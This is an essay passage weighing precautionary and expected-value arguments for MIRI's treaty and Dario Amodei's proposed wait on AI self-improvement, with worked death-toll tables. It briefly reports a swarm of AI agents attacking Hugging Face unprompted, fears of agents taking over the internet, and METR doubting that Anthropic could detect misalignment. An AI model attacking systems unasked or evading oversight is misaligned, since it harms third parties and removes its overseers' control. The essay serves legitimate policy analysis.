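In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Countries that signed would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and a new international agency would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in monitored facilities. The treaty would have no end date, though the agency could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

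Two clauses are openly precautionary. One would require countries to stop work that materially advances towards artificial superintelligence (ASI) "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI". The other would have the agency assume that any developer that broke the limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

Writing for MIRI's governance team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the same strict ceiling in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ceiling allows. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

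MIRI's researchers defend a treaty in three different ways. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with present methods. Anyone who believes this can support the treaty on expected value alone.

For readers who think the danger is smaller, Scher and colleagues argue that even "a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable", which sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. If "hundreds" means at least 200, their comparison implies a ceiling of 0.05 per cent or lower. But the comparison isn't decisive by itself. A nuclear regulator can demand a very safe reactor partly because people can get electricity in other ways, and nobody has another way to get what superintelligence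 might provide.

They also argue that racing to build superintelligence is riskier than the treaty. They admit that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, cost industry money, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. This comparison of dangers could persuade supporters of Peterson's principle, the lexical rule or expected value.

The treaty's means of enforcement are harder to justify as precaution. As a last resort, the draft would let countries sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence, including in countries that never signed. Attacking a nuclear-armed state could plausibly start a nuclear war. Under Steel's consistency requirement, if a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to forbid AI training, it is also enough to forbid the attack. The draft's notes describe a single superintelligence as "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange".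 If the two are equally bad, the attack makes sense only if it is less likely to start a war than the facility is to produce a superintelligence. Supporters of the attack therefore have to compare likelihoods rather than rely on the mere possibility of disaster.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes his proposal for a law that would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would be "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a government agency could make it much longer.

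In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks developers can't reduce the risks to zero but can make them "very small" by making the right choices. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. If Anthropic no longer believed this, he writes, it would stop building AI.

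In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described what had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, when studying the models' alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that today's models can teach researchers much more, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

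Amodei's proposal resembles the Rio clause because it calls for a measure with fairly small downsides without waiting for proof. But he also weighs the harm from delay against what researchers could learn from it, as someone calculating expected value would. His argument about 2023 is particularly hard to reconcile with a strong version of the principle, which would have required precaution then too if a catastrophe was plausible.

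Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference partly to competition and investor pressure. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. If companies began a wait of 60 to 90 days in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only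 two or three days. These figures are medians from a model whose estimates have very wide ranges.

Some critics want much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy the driver obviously needs to stop, but Amodei's first essay seemed to him like slowing to 50 km/h, and the 14-day wait like slowing to 85. The comparison is persuasive because a driver in fog loses almost nothing by stopping, so Gardiner's conditions hold. Stopping would be a much harder choice if the car were carrying a dying passenger to hospital.

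Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts but doesn't really argue that careful work can make the risk acceptable. If careful work can't make the risk very small, a wait of 60 to 90 days may be far too short, whether we judge it by expected value or by precaution.

### What delay costs and what it saves

Economists have studied these trade-offs with ordinary expected value. Jones has modelled how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth, and has asked how much it should spend to reduce the danger from AI. To answer the spending question, he starts from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If they value a statistical life at $10 million, each would pay up to $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per American.

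According to the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, some of Jones's calculations justify spending 1 per cent of national output every year, even with no weight on future generations. In Jones's main calculation without future generations, the figure is above 8 per cent. For comparison, he puts the cost of limiting deaths from Covid at around 4 per cent. So expected-value reasoning can support very expensive protection without any special rule for catastrophes. But these figures concern spending, and a government could spend 8 per cent of output on safety research while letting development continue.

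In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast society should adopt a new technology while it learns how dangerous the technology is. The best plan is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from misuse would be large and would grow with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. This supports Amodei's idea of slowing down as AI accelerates, though the model concerns the use of a technology rather than research on it.

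The main argument against delay, made in Bostrom's 2026 paper, is that superintelligence might save the roughly 170,000 people who die every day. For a rough calculation of how much this matters, suppose superintelligence either kills all 8 billion people alive today or immediately prevents all other deaths. The second outcome is even more optimistic than Bostrom's assumption. Suppose also that a two-year slowdown would halve the risk of extinction and a 20-year halt would remove it. The table shows the expected deaths among people alive today, in millions.

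| Risk of extinction without delay | No delay | Two-year slowdown | 20-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 204 | 1,241 |
| 10% | 800 | 524 | 1,241 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 2,124 | 1,241 |

The best policy is to go ahead if the risk is below about 3 per cent, to slow down if it is between 3 and 28 per cent, and to halt if it is higher. At MIRI's fallback figure of 10 per cent, a 20-year halt leads to more deaths than it prevents. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, a halt becomes the best policy when the risk reaches about 14 per cent.

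Counting future people changes the results much more. If extinction would also prevent the lives of 80 billion people, ten times the present population, and those lives count equally, a halt is best at any risk above about 2.5 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the treaty then passes easily without any precautionary principle. The Australian Treasury lecture mentions an estimate of a billion billion future people for every person who has ever lived. With numbers that large, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction would justify almost any delay, and expected-value reasoning becomes nearly as extreme as the lexical rule.

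Discounting has the opposite effect. If analysts discount future lives at 5 per cent a year, one person today outweighs 8 billion people living 500 years from now. Few people would accept this, but it shows why two economists who agree on the risk might disagree completely about the treaty.

Amodei's wait is much easier to justify. On these assumptions, a five-month delay would result in at most 25.5 million deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.32 percentage points. If two years of research would halve a 10 per cent risk at a steady rate, five months would lower it by about 1 point, three times what is needed. If the risk were only 1 per cent, five months would lower it by 0.1 points, which is too little unless future people count too.

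### Are the probabilities good enough?

Published estimates of the risk vary widely. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. They report that Amodei has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent in 2023. They also cite a 2023 survey, published in 2025, in which 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, so most gave a lower figure. MIRI's own view in 2026 was that catastrophe is the most likely result, which implies a chance of more than 50 per cent if that means likelier than all other results combined.

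These estimates are of different things. A catastrophe for civilisation may leave billions of people alive, and the survey question assumed that someone had already built AI that outperforms humans at every task. MIRI's estimate also assumes that the AI is built with present methods. So an official can't simply put their average in the table.

A critic of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* gives a low estimate of the chance of superintelligence in any one decade, well below 1 per cent, because there is little evidence that existing technology leads to it. This objection is now weak. The Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

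METR has also examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this conclusion was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

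If a model is safe because it is weak, its safety record is poor evidence about a successor that isn't weak. Whether superintelligence would kill everyone is scientifically uncertain in Steel's sense, because nobody has a confirmed way to predict it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* makes the related point that engineers can rely on direct measurements of a system when uncertainty is low, but may have only structural and theoretical arguments when it is very high.

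Expected-value reasoning can still be useful when the probability estimates are poor. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100 or even 1 in 10,000, but get confused at around 1 in a billion. Most published estimates of AI risk are large enough to reason about. And when every estimate supports the same policy, officials don't have to decide which is right. On the assumptions above, any estimate from 3 to 28 per cent favours the two-year slowdown over both going ahead and a 20-year halt. The poor quality of the estimates therefore matters more for the treaty than for a short wait.

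### One release at a time

Some philosophers doubt that adopting the precautionary principle would lead governments to restrict AI. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive powerful AI: technical obstacles stop progress, people ban the technology, the AI has harmless goals, or its makers reliably catch dangerous systems. They think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh (2025) agrees in her reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, because she thinks the precautionary principle may not even permit a ban.

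Vredenburgh's reason is that someone has to decide which choices to consider together. Each new model may add too little to the risk of extinction to trigger the principle, while bringing real benefits. A long series of such models may add a lot. The principle therefore recommends caution about the whole series but not about any single model, and it doesn't determine which of these to consider. She expects politicians to take the shorter view, as they have with climate change.

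The same problem affected Stefánsson's ceiling on risk. Vredenburgh overstates it slightly when she suggests that the principle would probably require developing a single model. If a model's risk is too small to trigger the principle, the principle doesn't apply, and the case for development comes from ordinary weighing of benefits. But she is right that a government that assesses models one at a time may never act.

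The Statement and the treaty largely avoid this problem because they apply to the whole effort to build superintelligence. The treaty's fixed limit on computation also stops a developer from arguing that one more training run makes no difference. Amodei's proposal is more vulnerable to it because the wait applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as significant. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every improvement, and he calls this assumption generous.

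Vredenburgh also distinguishes a sudden disaster, such as an AI takeover, from risks that accumulate as companies and governments come to depend on AI. She compares the accumulating risks to those that lead to a financial crisis. Banks can run down their reserves for years without trouble, until a shock they would once have survived brings down the whole system. None of the three proposals handles these risks well, because they focus on the most advanced models and would leave existing AI in use. Regulators would need something like the stress tests that central banks now use.

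She also has a moral objection to relying on accidents. A regulator who keeps safety rules weak because an accident might win support for a ban is using the victims as a mere means of protecting others. The strategy also requires an accident bad enough to change people's minds without killing everyone, which nobody can arrange.

### Restraint that others don't share

The other main objection to precaution about AI is that if only careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. Scher and colleagues accept this. In November 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the closest Chinese competitor would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to be worldwide, whereas Amodei cites the same danger to argue against stopping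 at all.

Precaution and expected value both favour restraint if it lowers the overall risk, and both may oppose it if a more careless rival takes the lead, so neither settles this disagreement. The size of the lead matters even for modest proposals. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American companies by up to five months, and their lead was about six months, the wait could use up most of it. A 14-day wait would put much less of the lead at risk, but it would also allow much less time for research.

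Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research immediately, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely China is to agree and how much of its lead the United States would lose during the negotiations, and the precautionary principle doesn't help to estimate either.

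Development might also make people safer in other ways. The Australian Treasury lecture describes a model by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner in which new technology raises the risk of extinction directly but also provides more resources for protection. If the second effect is large enough, slowing down increases the total risk, so even the lexical rule counts against it.

### Policies that only precaution supports

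Assuming that restraint doesn't just give a rival the lead, the lexical rule and expected-value reasoning both support something like Amodei's wait over a wide range of estimates. The lexical rule favours the wait if it lowers the risk of extinction at all. If two more years of research would halve the risk, expected-value reasoning favours waiting when the risk is above about 3 per cent, or above about 0.3 per cent if the 80 billion future people count. Someone could oppose the wait by arguing that a few months of research would achieve nothing, but in that case supporters of precaution would have no reason to want it either.

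The Statement is harder to classify because nobody knows how long a scientific consensus would take. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a ban would remove that risk, a ban lasting less than about 13 years would save more of the people alive today than would die because of the delay. At 1 per cent, the limit is about 16 months. A supporter who would keep the ban for longer must count future people, expect less benefit from superintelligence, or give extra weight to avoiding catastrophe, which is the only precautionary reason of the three.

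For people who share MIRI's view of the danger, the case for the treaty doesn't depend on precaution either. A precautionary principle is needed to persuade people who put the risk at 10 per cent, count only those alive today and expect superintelligence to save nearly all of them, because on those assumptions the two-year slowdown has the best expected result. The slowdown still leaves a 5 per cent risk of extinction, which is above the ceiling that Scher and colleagues suggest. Their ceiling would therefore require the halt, even though the halt would result in about 717 million more expected deaths than the slowdown.

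The treaty also has a more moderate precautionary defence. Suppose an official can't rule out any estimate between 2 and 50 per cent. Going ahead is best at the bottom of the range, slowing down in the middle and halting at the top, so expected-value reasoning doesn't determine which to choose. Maximin over the set of estimates selects halting, because its worst expected result is 1,241 million deaths, compared with 2,124 million for slowing down and 4,000 million for going ahead. Stewart's rule also selects halting, since each policy is best on some estimate.

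But if the highest credible estimate were 25 per cent, the worst expected results would be 2,000 million, 1,124 million and 1,241 million, and both rules would select the slowdown. An official who uses either rule therefore has to decide whether MIRI's estimate is credible enough to include.
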